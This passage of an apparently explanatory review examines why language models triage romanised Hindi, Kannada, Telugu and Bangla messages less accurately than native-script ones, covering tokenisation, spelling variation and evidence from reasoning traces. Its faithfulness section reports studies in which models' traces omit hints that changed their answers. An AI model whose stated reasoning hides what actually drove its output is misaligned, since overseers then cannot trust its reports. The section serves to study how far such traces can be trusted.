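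The problem probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 3.8 points remained on prompts where Qwen3-32B had apparently interpreted both versions correctly. A garbled translation would usually fail that check, but a fluent one that softened a symptom would pass. In a cleaner design, native speakers would read the native-script message and type it as they would on their phones. That would keep the meaning the same and restore the natural spelling.

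### Bangla sentences from the internet

Another parallel test, *5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026), starts with 6,000 short sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla (Bengali). They average about 11 tokens and come from YouTube comments, Facebook groups, Reddit, news sites and earlier datasets. Speakers of each dialect rejected about a third of the candidates, including any that mixed in a lot of English. The test therefore has few of the English words that may help models with code-mixed health messages.

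Each entry has the sentence in Bangla script and in Latin letters, a version in Standard Bangla, an English translation and a label. The label is "subjective" if the sentence expresses an opinion, feeling or preference, and "objective" if it states or asks for a fact. When a second annotator labelled 1,500 of the sentences, the kappa was 0.78.

Jawad and colleagues tested seven models on about 600 of these items, roughly 100 from each dialect and 100 in Standard Bangla. The models had to translate each sentence into English and decide whether it was subjective. The table shows their zero-shot scores, meaning the prompts gave instructions but no worked examples. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words, and runs of up to four words, also occur in a human translation. F1 here is the simple average of the scores for the two labels.

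| Model | BLEU, native | BLEU, romanised | Loss | F1, native | F1, romanised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 6.3 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 12.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 13.4 | 66.2 | 64.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 15.6 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 65.1 | 59.7 | 5.4 |
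| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 34.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 41.3 | 42.4 | −1.1 |

Every model translated romanised text less well, although Qwen-3-4B's scores are meaningless because 91% of its output was unusable. Complete mistranslations rose from 29.1% to 40.0% of outputs when the text was romanised.

Classification suffered much less. Jawad and colleagues write that romanised input does worse across all the models and tasks, but two of the seven models scored slightly higher on it when classifying. With 215 subjective sentences out of 600, flipping a coin would score about 49. Both models scored below that in Bangla script, so romanisation could not have lowered their scores much.

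A third task was to rewrite each dialect sentence in Standard Bangla, scored with chrF++, which is based mainly on matching runs of characters. Gemini 3 Flash lost 6.5 points on romanised input and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.7, so rewriting looks more like translation than classification. Part of that loss is built into the task, because the dialect and the standard share many words. A model that copied the dialect sentence in Bangla script would score 39.7, while one that copied the romanised sentence would score almost nothing.

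### Why the task changes the loss

Translating a sentence requires understanding nearly every word, but one clue is often enough to classify it. The labelling rules treat "What kind of cake do you prefer?" as subjective and "What time does the office close?" as objective. A model that recognises the word for "prefer" but not the word for "cake" can still label the first question correctly, but will mistranslate it.

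The scores exaggerate this difference. In short sentences, small mistakes lower BLEU sharply. If the human translation is "Which place do you prefer for curd?" and the model writes "they" instead of "you", the two have no run of four words in common, and the basic formula gives that sentence zero. Classification scores, meanwhile, should be measured from what guessing would achieve. Gemini 3 Flash was only about 21 points above a coin flip in Bangla script, and it lost 2.6 of those points, or 13%, with romanised text. Its translation score fell by 14%, so measured this way, the two tasks suffered about equally. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the losses were 13% in classification and 35% in translation, so the tasks do seem to make different demands on that model.

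Triage probably falls between the two. The label depends on a few particular words, so a model doesn't need to understand every word, but one that confuses bleeding with back pain misses important information even if both count as emergencies. A small script gap in triage therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model would translate a message well or write a sensible reply to it. This matters for systems such as Noora Health's, which translates each message into English before deciding how urgent it is.

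### The choice of spelling

The romanised Bangla follows the conventions of Avro, a program for typing Bangla on a Latin keyboard. Jawad and colleagues also tried two formal schemes, ITRANS and ISO 15919, on three of the models. The table gives the drop in translation quality compared with Bangla script, in chrF++ points.

| Model | Avro | ITRANS | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
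| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.0 | 14.2 | 12.1 |

Changing the romanisation scheme tripled GPT-4o-mini's loss on the same sentences. The effect of writing Bangla in Latin letters therefore depends on the scheme, and the HealthBench gap would presumably also change if someone romanised the prompts differently.

The losses Jawad and colleagues report are not necessarily lower bounds. They argue that Avro is the mildest of the three schemes, but Gemini's loss was slightly smaller with ISO 15919 than with Avro. Hardly anyone writes Facebook comments in either formal scheme, so the more important comparison is between Avro and casual spelling. Casual spelling could cause larger or smaller losses than Avro, because it is less consistent but may be closer to what the models saw in training.

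It is also unclear which version of each sentence came first. According to the description of the annotation work, annotators entered romanised text into an Avro editor and then corrected the Bangla script it produced. The analysis instead treats the romanised text as derived from the Bangla version, and mechanically converting it back to Bangla script recovers almost none of the loss. If annotators corrected mistakes only in the Bangla version, errors left in the romanised text could account for some of the gap.

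### Results that are too regular

Jawad and colleagues also tested the models with 36 worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), and fine-tuned (further trained) four of them on 160 sentences per dialect. Strangely, all seven models lost exactly 2.0 F1 points on romanised text in few-shot classification, and all four fine-tuned models lost exactly 12.0 BLEU points, although the paper's text gives a range of 12 to 17.

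The same drops appear within individual dialects. Gemini 3 Flash's few-shot F1 falls by 2 points in both Barisal (87.5 to 85.5) and Chittagong (54.3 to 52.3). The fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B loses 12 BLEU points in both Barisal (84.7 to 72.7) and Chittagong (45.5 to 33.5), even though Chittagong is a much harder dialect.

Independent measurements would almost never show the same loss for all seven models. With a few hundred sentences, a few different answers are enough to move a score by several tenths of a point. Even if each of the other six models had a one-in-twenty chance of matching the first model's loss to the nearest tenth, all six would match about once in 64 million attempts. The romanised scores look like the native-script scores with a constant subtracted, and the paper does not explain why.

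Other figures from these tests are also inconsistent. The fine-tuned models lose 12 points of BLEU on romanised text but 43 to 47 points of chrF++, although both scores are supposed to describe the same translations. With few-shot prompting, Gemini's translation score is much higher for romanised text than for Bangla script in Chittagong (50.5 against 30.7), but much lower in Standard Bangla (8.6 against 49.1). The results from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning can't measure the effect of romanised input because, according to a note in the appendix, the models received Bangla script and produced romanised text.

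One example raises a separate doubt about the fine-tuned models. A Bangla sentence about mango juice has the human translation "I love my orange juice". The paper presents the model's translation as perfect because it matches the human one word for word. Since the model reproduced the annotators' mistake exactly, its training data probably included the same sentence or one very like it.

The zero-shot results look more believable. Their losses vary between models, as real measurements do, and chrF++ also drops, from 62.1 to 57.8 for Gemini and from 29.4 to 23.2 for Mistral-7B. But the problems elsewhere are a reason for caution about the whole paper. Its zero-shot scores usefully support the view that romanisation harms translation more than it harms simple classification, but its few-shot and fine-tuning comparisons between scripts should carry very little weight.

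### Untidy messages in English

Both parallel tests used romanised text that is probably neater than what most people type. An experiment in English suggests that untidiness matters by itself. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made realistic changes to patient messages, such as adding typing errors or making the style more informal. The changes left the medical content the same but still affected the treatment advice that language models gave. According to MIT News, the findings show that non-clinical information affects models' output in ways that researchers had not known about.

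English has a standard spelling and far more training text than any other language, so neither an unfamiliar script nor a shortage of data can explain the changes in advice. Typing errors and informality may well have the same effect in romanised Hindi, where irregular spelling is much more common. Some of the gap in the WhatsApp data could therefore come from untidy writing, which would also affect careless typists in Devanagari. The English experiment can't show how much, because it measured changes in advice rather than accuracy on triage labels.

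Gourabathina suggested to MIT News that this weakness arises partly because developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but people then use them for different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Exam questions are carefully written, so a model can do well on them without ever processing a message like *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye*.

Blaming a model for reacting to style would be unfair if doctors react the same way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment choices of clinicians and models when the gender, style or format of a case changes. Such changes can hide or play down clinical details, and a careful doctor might then decide differently too.

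In the WhatsApp study, annotators labelled a sample of 200 messages twice and agreed on 87.9% of those in native script and 87.1% of those in romanised text. People who know the language seem to find romanised messages about as easy to judge as those in native script, although the sample is too small to rule out a small difference. Full agreement among the four leading models was nearly ten points lower for romanised text.

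## Understanding a message and still giving it the wrong label

A model may mislabel a romanised message, such as one in Telugu, because it misreads the text, in which case a translation might help. If it understands the message but still chooses the wrong label, clearer triage rules might help more.

In the first version of the WhatsApp study, Khullar and colleagues called the failure "decisional" and "not semantic", meaning that the models recovered what a message meant but still chose the wrong label. The revision gives figures, which support this claim much better for Hindi than for Kannada or Telugu.

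### A good paraphrase with the wrong label

The clearest example is the pregnancy question *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, which GPT-4o labelled Insufficient Information instead of Non-Emergency. Its explanation begins by describing the message as too vague to judge, but then fairly paraphrases it as a general inquiry about what to do or avoid at 8 months, with no symptoms mentioned. Such a question is normally a Non-Emergency.

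GPT-4o again noted no urgent symptoms in the similar question in Marathi script, about what care to take in the eighth month, but this time it chose Non-Emergency. It treated the lack of symptoms as reassuring, whereas it had treated it as missing information in the romanised message.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake with *Tika kb lgega isko*. It correctly translated the message as a question about when "this one" will get the vaccine, but labelled it Insufficient Information because the sender had given no symptoms or clinical context. Given a Hindi question in Devanagari about when children should get their vaccines, the model described it as routine and labelled it Non-Emergency.

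These comparisons are suggestive, but the messages aren't identical. The sender doesn't identify who "this one" is, while the Devanagari question is about children in general. GPT-4o's explanation of the romanised pregnancy question refers only to "8 months", which could be the age of a baby. For the Marathi question, GPT-4o wrote "eighth month of pregnancy", although neither message contains the word "pregnancy". It may therefore have understood the romanised message less fully than its paraphrase suggests. The label should have been the same either way, since general advice about an eight-month-old baby isn't urgent.

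The romanised examples that Khullar and colleagues give for this claim are all in Hindi, the language in which the models performed best on romanised text, so they are little evidence about Kannada.

### Explanations that come after the label

The prompt required each model to give the triage rules it was using, then the label, then a short explanation in English. A language model generates text in order, with each token depending on the ones before it. GPT-4o wrote the label "Insufficient Information" before it explained that the pregnancy question was too vague, so the explanation could only have justified the label after the fact.

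GPT-4o's explanation is still evidence that it understood the message, because it could hardly have paraphrased a message it couldn't read. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model used that meaning when it chose the label.

Khullar and colleagues also looked for patterns across all the explanations, judging answers against the first version's model-generated labels. Words such as "language" and "translate" were disproportionately common when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3-80B explained wrong labels. Phrases like "the language appears to be" were more frequent for romanised messages. The researchers take this as a sign that the models identify language and script as possible sources of difficulty. It could equally mean that models choose the wrong label when they have trouble reading the message, which would be evidence against the claim that they understand it.

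The words "lack", "context" and "detail" are less informative. They are among Claude's 30 most frequent nouns and verbs when it is wrong, but not when it is right. This is almost automatic, because models overuse the label Insufficient Information, and Claude can hardly justify that label without writing that something is missing.

The researchers also measured how often an explanation repeated at least three words from the message, ignoring very common words. For romanised messages, four of the five leading models did this more often when the label was right. Claude did it in 44.2% of explanations with right labels and 36.9% of those with wrong ones. Qwen3-80B showed the opposite pattern, with 44.4% for right labels and 58.2% for wrong ones. Khullar and colleagues suggest that copying may help a model anchor its analysis in the message. A simpler explanation is that English words are the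 easiest to repeat when writing in English, and the models already did better on romanised messages that contained some English.

### How many errors follow a correct reading

For the revision, Khullar and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read the traces for the romanised messages that Qwen3-32B had mislabelled and judge whether Qwen3-32B had understood each message adequately. GPT-5.1's judgements agreed with those of human readers with a kappa of 0.705, close to the agreement between the annotators who labelled the messages.

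| Romanised messages | Errors that followed adequate comprehension |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Hindi | 72.6% |
| WhatsApp, Telugu | 26.1% |
| WhatsApp, Kannada | 19.4% |
| WhatsApp, all six languages | about 45% |
| HealthBench, all six languages | about 57% |

The figures for all six languages add up the errors in each one, which hides a very large difference between languages. In Hindi, nearly three quarters of the errors followed an adequate reading, so the first version's claim mostly holds there. The failure is mainly in understanding the message in Kannada, where about four fifths of the errors followed a misreading, and in Telugu, where about three quarters did.

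The share is higher on HealthBench than on the WhatsApp messages, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the HealthBench translations in tidier spelling. The two sets of messages also differ in length, subject and available labels, so spelling may not be the whole reason.

Random mistakes by GPT-5.1 are unlikely to have caused the difference between Hindi and Kannada, because they push every share towards 50% and so make languages look more alike. A kappa of 0.705 means just over 85% agreement if the two categories are equally common. If the human readers were always right and GPT-5.1 was equally likely to mislabel either category, the true shares would be about 82% for Hindi and 7% for Kannada.

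Systematic mistakes are more worrying. GPT-5.1 may read romanised Kannada less well than romanised Hindi, and could then reject some correct interpretations and accept others that leave out an important detail. Under the triage rules, words such as "very", "constant" and "unbearable" strengthen the case for Emergency. If a sender reports unbearable pain and the trace mentions only pain, a judge might reasonably call the comprehension adequate, although the model has lost a detail that affects the label. Any resulting labelling error is then counted as a bad decision rather than a partial misreading.

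The shares also come from a single model, which was not among the eight in the main comparison. A stronger model might read Kannada much better and make a larger proportion of its mistakes after understanding the message.

### Messages understood in both scripts

Models also mislabel native-script messages that they have understood. So even in Hindi, where most errors followed an adequate reading, that pattern doesn't show that romanisation caused the errors.

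To isolate the effect of script, Khullar and colleagues returned to the parallel HealthBench prompts and kept only the pairs in which Qwen3-32B had adequately understood both versions. This left 1,527 of the 2,718 possible pairs (453 prompts in six languages), or 56%. On these, the model's weighted F1 was 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in romanised text.

This is the best evidence that models can understand a romanised message and still misclassify it because of its form, but the effect is small. If F1 is treated as the percentage of correct labels, then of every 100 prompts it had understood, the model mislabelled about 25 in native script and about 29 in romanised text. Romanisation therefore added only about 4 errors to the 25 the model would make anyway.

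In about 57% of the errors on romanised HealthBench prompts, the model had understood the message adequately, but romanisation probably accounts for only a small part of these errors. Measuring how much of the gap between romanised and native-script prompts comes from misreading and how much from bad decisions would require the same analysis of the errors on native-script prompts.

Chance could also have contributed to the 3.9-point difference. If the model labels only one version correctly in a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error for 1,527 independent pairs would be about 2.5 points either way. But the pairs aren't independent, since the same prompt can appear in up to six languages. If the model tends to mislabel the same prompts in Marathi and Nepali, for example, the margin could be 4 or 5 points. The difference is probably real, but it isn't far from what chance alone could produce.

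The results for single languages are much less certain. In Punjabi, the romanised versions scored 0.8 points higher than the native-script versions. Even if all 453 Punjabi pairs had passed the filter, the margin of error would be between 4 and 5 points, so a modest loss is still possible. In Kannada, the romanised versions scored 11.2 points lower, but only 145 pairs remained. On the same assumption as before, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true loss could be from about 3 to 19 points.

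The Kannada result is hard to interpret for another reason. The filter removed about two thirds of the Kannada prompts, and the rest should have been the easiest to read, yet they show the largest loss of any language. Romanised spelling may disturb the model's decisions more in Kannada. It seems at least as likely that the filter kept prompts the model had only partly understood, and that it kept more of them in Kannada because the model reads it poorly.

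### The wording of the prompt

The model may also have understood a message but applied a different rule from the annotators. The WhatsApp prompt classes routine questions as Non-Emergency, but it also classes messages too vague to match any symptom as Insufficient Information. GPT-4o's explanation that the pregnancy question was "too vague" resembles the second rule, and Claude's explanation for the vaccine question also relies on the lack of symptoms.

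When both rules seem to apply, the prompt's phrase "poorly written messages" could determine which one the model follows, because it suggests that informal spelling such as *krna chaiye ky ni* counts as missing information.

That can't be the full explanation, because the HealthBench prompt lacks the phrase and the model still did worse on romanised messages it appeared to understand. But an uncertain model could use HealthBench's conditionally emergent class much like Insufficient Information.

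In one trace, Qwen3-32B processed a romanised Hindi prompt describing stomach pain and fever three days after colon surgery. It identified all of these facts, described the symptoms as red flags and wrote that complications after an operation require "immediate care", which closely matches the definition of an emergent prompt. It then wrote that the message lacked details such as the severity of the pain, and labelled it conditionally emergent. A single trace can't establish a pattern, but GPT-4o's reasoning about the pregnancy question was similar. Both models recovered the content of the message and then gave too much weight to what the sender had left out.

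Researchers could test how much the prompt's wording matters by deleting "poorly written", stating that general questions without symptoms are Non-Emergency, and running the revised prompt on both scripts. If the wording causes most of the extra Insufficient Information labels on romanised messages, most of those labels should disappear.

### Labels that change between runs

Khullar and colleagues' first explanation for these errors was that irregular spelling narrows the margin between Non-Emergency and Insufficient Information. In their temperature test, which is relevant to this explanation, Qwen3-32B's labels were less stable on romanised prompts.

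Temperature controls how a model turns its internal scores into a choice. If each option $i$ has a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature zero, the model picks the option with the highest score. If it is choosing between two labels whose scores differ by 3, it picks the lower-scoring one about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at temperature 0.5. If the scores differ by only 0.5, it picks the lower-scoring one about 38% of the time at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 0.5. Frequent changes in the label across repeated runs are therefore a sign that the scores were close.

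That fits the idea of a narrower margin, but it doesn't show where the uncertainty arises. Qwen3-32B writes a trace before choosing a label, and temperature affects every token of that trace. The model might interpret a romanised phrase as "pain" in one run and "severe pain" in another, and each reading could lead fairly consistently to a different label. Label changes caused by unstable comprehension would then look the same as those caused by an unstable decision. A better measure would count label changes only among runs in which the model gave the message the same meaning.

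### What a trace can reveal about a decision

The error analysis and the paired comparison both assume that a trace shows how the model understood the message when it chose a label. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer, and a trace can be accurate and sensible without being faithful.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how this can happen. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning trace. But the model still has access to the prompt when it writes its answer, so something in the prompt can also affect the answer directly. The paper gives the example of a misleading hint that changes a model's answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

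Romanised spelling could work in the same way. The trace would contain the same paraphrase for both scripts, but the spelling would still affect the label directly. This would produce the result Khullar and colleagues found in some of their pairs, where the model read both versions adequately but labelled only one correctly.

To measure how often reasoning traces leave out a cause of the answer, researchers usually add hints to the questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

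These rates don't transfer directly to triage, because a hint points to one answer and romanised spelling doesn't. They do show that a readable trace can omit something that changed the result, and that this risk varies a lot between models. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answer texts. If triage is similar, Qwen3-32B's traces are better evidence of what influenced the label than the short explanations GPT-4o and Claude gave after their labels.

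There is also more positive evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a fraction of the largest improvement possible:

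$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion also held for reasoning traces. But for Qwen3-32B, the model whose traces Khullar and colleagues used, 7.4% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

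Traces therefore contain real information about the criteria a model applies, and it would be wrong to dismiss them as stories made up afterwards. However, Mayne and colleagues changed only facts about the patient, such as age or type of chest pain, and kept the spelling normal. A trace might show that fever matters to a model without showing that the spelling *krna* matters too.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives a further reason to treat the error analysis and the paired comparison differently. It reports that explanations for correct clinical answers often had less causal connection to the answer than explanations for incorrect ones. If this holds for triage, the error analysis is somewhat more reliable, because it uses only traces that led to wrong labels, while the paired comparison also relies on many that led to correct labels.

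*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence check whether the traces represent the model's decision process. Agreement between GPT-5.1 and human readers shows that they interpreted the same text similarly, but it doesn't provide this check, because both could be wrong about what caused the label.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more direct test by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed steps from a model's medical reasoning one at a time and counted a step as causal only if the answer changed. In triage, researchers could remove the sentence in which the model paraphrases the message. If the label stayed the same, the model probably didn't need the paraphrase to choose it. According to the review, a changed answer doesn't prove that the original explanation was faithful. One reason may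 be that removing text can disturb a model in other ways. Another approach, listed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is to make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and see whether its answer changes.

### Giving the model the correct meaning

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested understanding without judging the trace in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* They gave models maths and science questions in ten languages, then repeated the test with a correct English translation at the start of the trace, as if the model had produced it. Any improvement should come mostly from correcting the model's misunderstanding of the question.

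The translation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Telugu on the easiest maths problems from 69.9% to 87.7%, while its accuracy in English stayed at about 95% or 96%. This removed about two thirds of the gap between the two languages. On the science questions, accuracy in Telugu rose from 71.1% to 77.2%, within about a point of English. Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the difference in accuracy between languages.

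These questions were in native-script Telugu and were not about triage. Still, the result agrees with the revised WhatsApp study, where about three quarters of the errors in romanised Telugu followed a misreading. It agrees much less with the claim in that study's first version that the failure isn't semantic.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to detect a misunderstanding by reading traces. Kang and colleagues counted a question as misunderstood if the model answered it wrongly at first but correctly once given the translation. They then had GPT-4.1-mini identify these questions from the original traces and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on understood and misunderstood questions. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7% on maths and 55.6% on science for Qwen3-4B's traces, and about 52% and 51% for those of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from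 OpenAI.

GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini and may well be a better judge. The test also made the judge look somewhat worse than it was, because some of the wrong answers that translation seemed to fix would have been right on a second attempt without it. But if misreadings often don't show up in a trace, some of the errors that Khullar and colleagues attribute to bad decisions came from misunderstanding the message.

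There is also evidence that a model can understand a message and still answer wrongly. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept maths problems in English, the language the models handle best, and asked them to reason in other languages. Accuracy could drop sharply. Reasoning in another language probably explains little of the script gap in triage, since Qwen3-32B reasoned in English about the romanised surgery prompt.

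Kang and colleagues' method would suit triage well. Researchers could start Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace with a human translation of each romanised message, keep the original in the prompt, and do the same for the native-script version. Any remaining difference between the two scripts would need an explanation other than the model failing to understand the message. On present evidence, the translations would probably fix many errors in Kannada and Telugu, but far fewer in Hindi.

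## Why romanised text is harder for a language model

Models misread many romanised messages in Kannada and Telugu. They also mislabel some romanised Hindi messages that they seem to have read correctly. Researchers have proposed several causes: the way romanised words break into tokens, the sounds that Latin letters fail to distinguish, the number of competing spellings, and a separation between scripts inside the model. These are hard to test separately. For example, an unusual spelling also breaks into unusual tokens, so an experiment that changes the spelling usually changes the tokens too. Some of the most useful evidence comes from models that have little or no trouble with romanised text.

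### From a word to tokens

The Hindi word for a vaccination is टीका. In the WhatsApp messages that Khullar and colleagues quote, one sender spells it *tika* and another *teka*. The table shows how a tokeniser might split the three forms. The splits are only illustrative, because each family of models has its own list of tokens.

| Form | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| टीका, native script | टीका |
| *tika*, a common romanisation | *tik* + *a* |
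| *teka*, a rare spelling | *te* + *ka* |

A model represents each token as a list of numbers learned from every place the token occurred in training. If टीका is a single token, its numbers reflect how people use that word. The numbers for *tik* and *a* reflect every word that contains those pieces, in every language that uses Latin letters. The model has to combine them into the meaning of *tika* in its layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. It can learn to do this well if *tika* is frequent enough in its training text. But *te* + *ka* is much rarer there, and *ka* on its own is the Hindi word for "of".

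Some romanised words also look like English ones. One sender asked *4 manth me kya kya karna chaiye*, meaning "what should one do in the fourth month?" Here *me* is Hindi for "in", but in mostly English training text it is usually the English pronoun. English words in a romanised message help a model only if the sender spells them recognisably. This sender spelt "month" by ear, and another reported that a baby had *goindice*, meaning jaundice, which is an emergency under the triage rules.

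### Token counts and unusual splits

Jawad and colleagues counted the tokens in their Bangla sentences and found that romanised text usually breaks into fewer tokens than Bangla script. This is evidence against the idea that romanised text is harder for a model because it breaks into too many tokens.

| Model | Tokens per character, Bangla script | Tokens per character, romanised | Romanised tokens ÷ native tokens | Slope of the script gap |
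|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 60.9 |

A rate above 1 means that the tokeniser often cuts a single Bangla character into several pieces. It does this when it has no token for the character and falls back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Llama-3.1-8B needs only about a third as many tokens for a romanised sentence as for one in Bangla script, but still translates it much less well, so the length of the input can't be the problem.

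The last column is about individual sentences. For each one, Jawad and colleagues took the gap between a model's translation from Bangla script and its translation from romanised text, measured with COMET, a neural network that rates translations out of about 100. They then fitted a line:

$$\text{gap} = \alpha + \beta \times \frac{\text{romanised tokens}}{\text{native tokens}}$$

The slope $\beta$ was positive for all four open models, so romanised sentences that split into more tokens than usual, relative to their Bangla versions, tend to have larger gaps. A token ratio 0.1 higher corresponds to an expected gap about 6 points larger for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 points larger for Gemma-4-4B. Jawad and colleagues conclude that the way the text splits matters, even though the total number of tokens does not.

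This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ratio also rises when the Bangla version needs unusually few tokens, as it would if its words were common. A model should translate common Bangla words well, which would widen the gap even if the romanised text were no harder. The regression also uses only the fine-tuned models, whose romanised BLEU scores were suspiciously regular, although the COMET losses vary between models, from about 25 to 28 points.

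Even a reliable correlation would not show whether the unusual token split or the rarity of the word causes the errors. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same spelling split into tokens in different ways.

### Sounds that Latin letters merge

Indian scripts mark some differences in sound that romanised text often drops. Three pairs of Hindi words show how this happens.

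| Difference | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel length | पीला "yellow", पिला "give to drink" | *pila* for both |
| Aspiration, a puff of breath after a consonant | भारी "heavy", बारी "turn" | *bhari* and *bari*, or *bari* for both |
| Nasal vowel | हैं "are", है "is" | *hain* and *hai*, or *hai* for both |

The first pair could matter in triage. A yellow baby may have jaundice, whereas a question about giving a baby milk is usually routine.

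Jawad and colleagues say that their romanisation of Bangla loses distinctions including vowel length, aspiration and nasal sounds. Their conversion table confirms this for vowel length, since long and short *i* share a letter, as do long and short *u*. Two different nasal consonants also both become *n*. But the table keeps aspiration, with *kh* for the breathy form of *k*. Latin letters can show aspiration, and it disappears only when a typist leaves out the *h*, as in *barashtachaar* for *bhrashtachar* ("corruption").

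To test how much these merges matter, Jawad and colleagues used fixed rules to convert the romanised sentences back into Bangla script. Between 14% and 21% of the characters came out wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's translation score (chrF++) was 62.1 for the original script, 57.8 for the romanised text and 55.6 for the restored script. They infer that romanisation permanently destroyed the information.

The scores, however, suggest that a reader can recover some of the information missing from romanised spelling by using the rest of the sentence. Gemini did better with the romanised text than with the restored version, so it was probably already using context to resolve ambiguities that the fixed rules got wrong. A language model that rewrites the whole message in native script can also recover much of what fixed rules cannot.

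The formal scheme ISO 15919 uses dots and bars to preserve nearly all of these distinctions, so it should do the least harm if merged sounds are the main problem. But it lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance nearly three times as much as the less precise Avro spelling did, and the two lowered Gemini's performance by about the same amount. At least for GPT-4o-mini, unfamiliar letters seem to be a much bigger problem than merged sounds.

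The cleanest test is to train one model on native script and another on romanised text. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, did this with small encoders, which analyse text rather than write it. For each of six languages, they trained three encoders from scratch on the same documents with the same computing budget. One used the original script, one used plain Latin letters produced by the program URoman, and one used the output of UConv, which adds accents to keep more distinctions. They then trained the encoders further on five tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or a user's intent. The average scores were as follows.

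| Language | Native script | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

The Hindi scores differ by less than the variation between training runs, so an encoder trained only on romanised Hindi did as well as one trained on Devanagari. The Chinese results show that the method can detect severe information loss. Many Chinese characters share the same romanised syllable, and URoman also removes the tone marks that would distinguish some of them.

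Merged sounds are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in Hindi, but they could matter more in very short messages. On average, romanised encoders lost more on tasks that label individual words than on tasks that classify a whole text, though most of that difference came from Chinese and Japanese. Ebing and colleagues explain that longer text usually contains enough context to resolve an ambiguous word. A message like *baby pila hai* contains little context, although *hai* ("is") makes "yellow" the more likely meaning of *pila*.

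### One word in many spellings

Even when Latin letters can represent a word adequately, people spell it in different ways, which divides the word's training examples among several spellings. Suppose a training collection contains टीका 1,000 times in Devanagari and 100 times in romanised text. If 60 of those 100 are *tika*, 30 are *teeka*, 8 are *tikaa* and 2 are *teka*, a model has 1,000 examples of the Devanagari form to learn from but only 2 of *teka*. These numbers are invented, but some imbalance of this kind is almost certain.

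Nothing in the text marks the four spellings as one word, so the model has to infer this from the similar words around them, such as *baby* and *lagega* ("will be given"). But the spelling of those surrounding words can vary too. Senders in the WhatsApp data write *kab* or *kb* for "when", and *lagega* or *lgega*. A sentence in which five words each have two possible spellings can be written in 32 ways.

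This would be a problem even if the tokeniser treated every spelling as a single token. It would also affect tidy messages, because the model has learned *tika* from 60 examples and टीका from 1,000. That may help explain why models still did worse on the neatly romanised HealthBench prompts. A message with *teka* would be even harder for the model.

Variation in spelling is a plausible cause, and it fits the small gaps in Hindi, which has the most romanised text. But the direct evidence for it is weak. Jawad and colleagues support this part of their explanation with a comparison of three romanisation schemes. But each scheme spells a given word in only one way, so the comparison tests the effect of unfamiliar spellings rather than varied ones. A direct test would need a model with public training data. Researchers could count how often each spelling occurs in that data, then give the model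 the same message in common and rare spellings.

### Uncertainty about the next token

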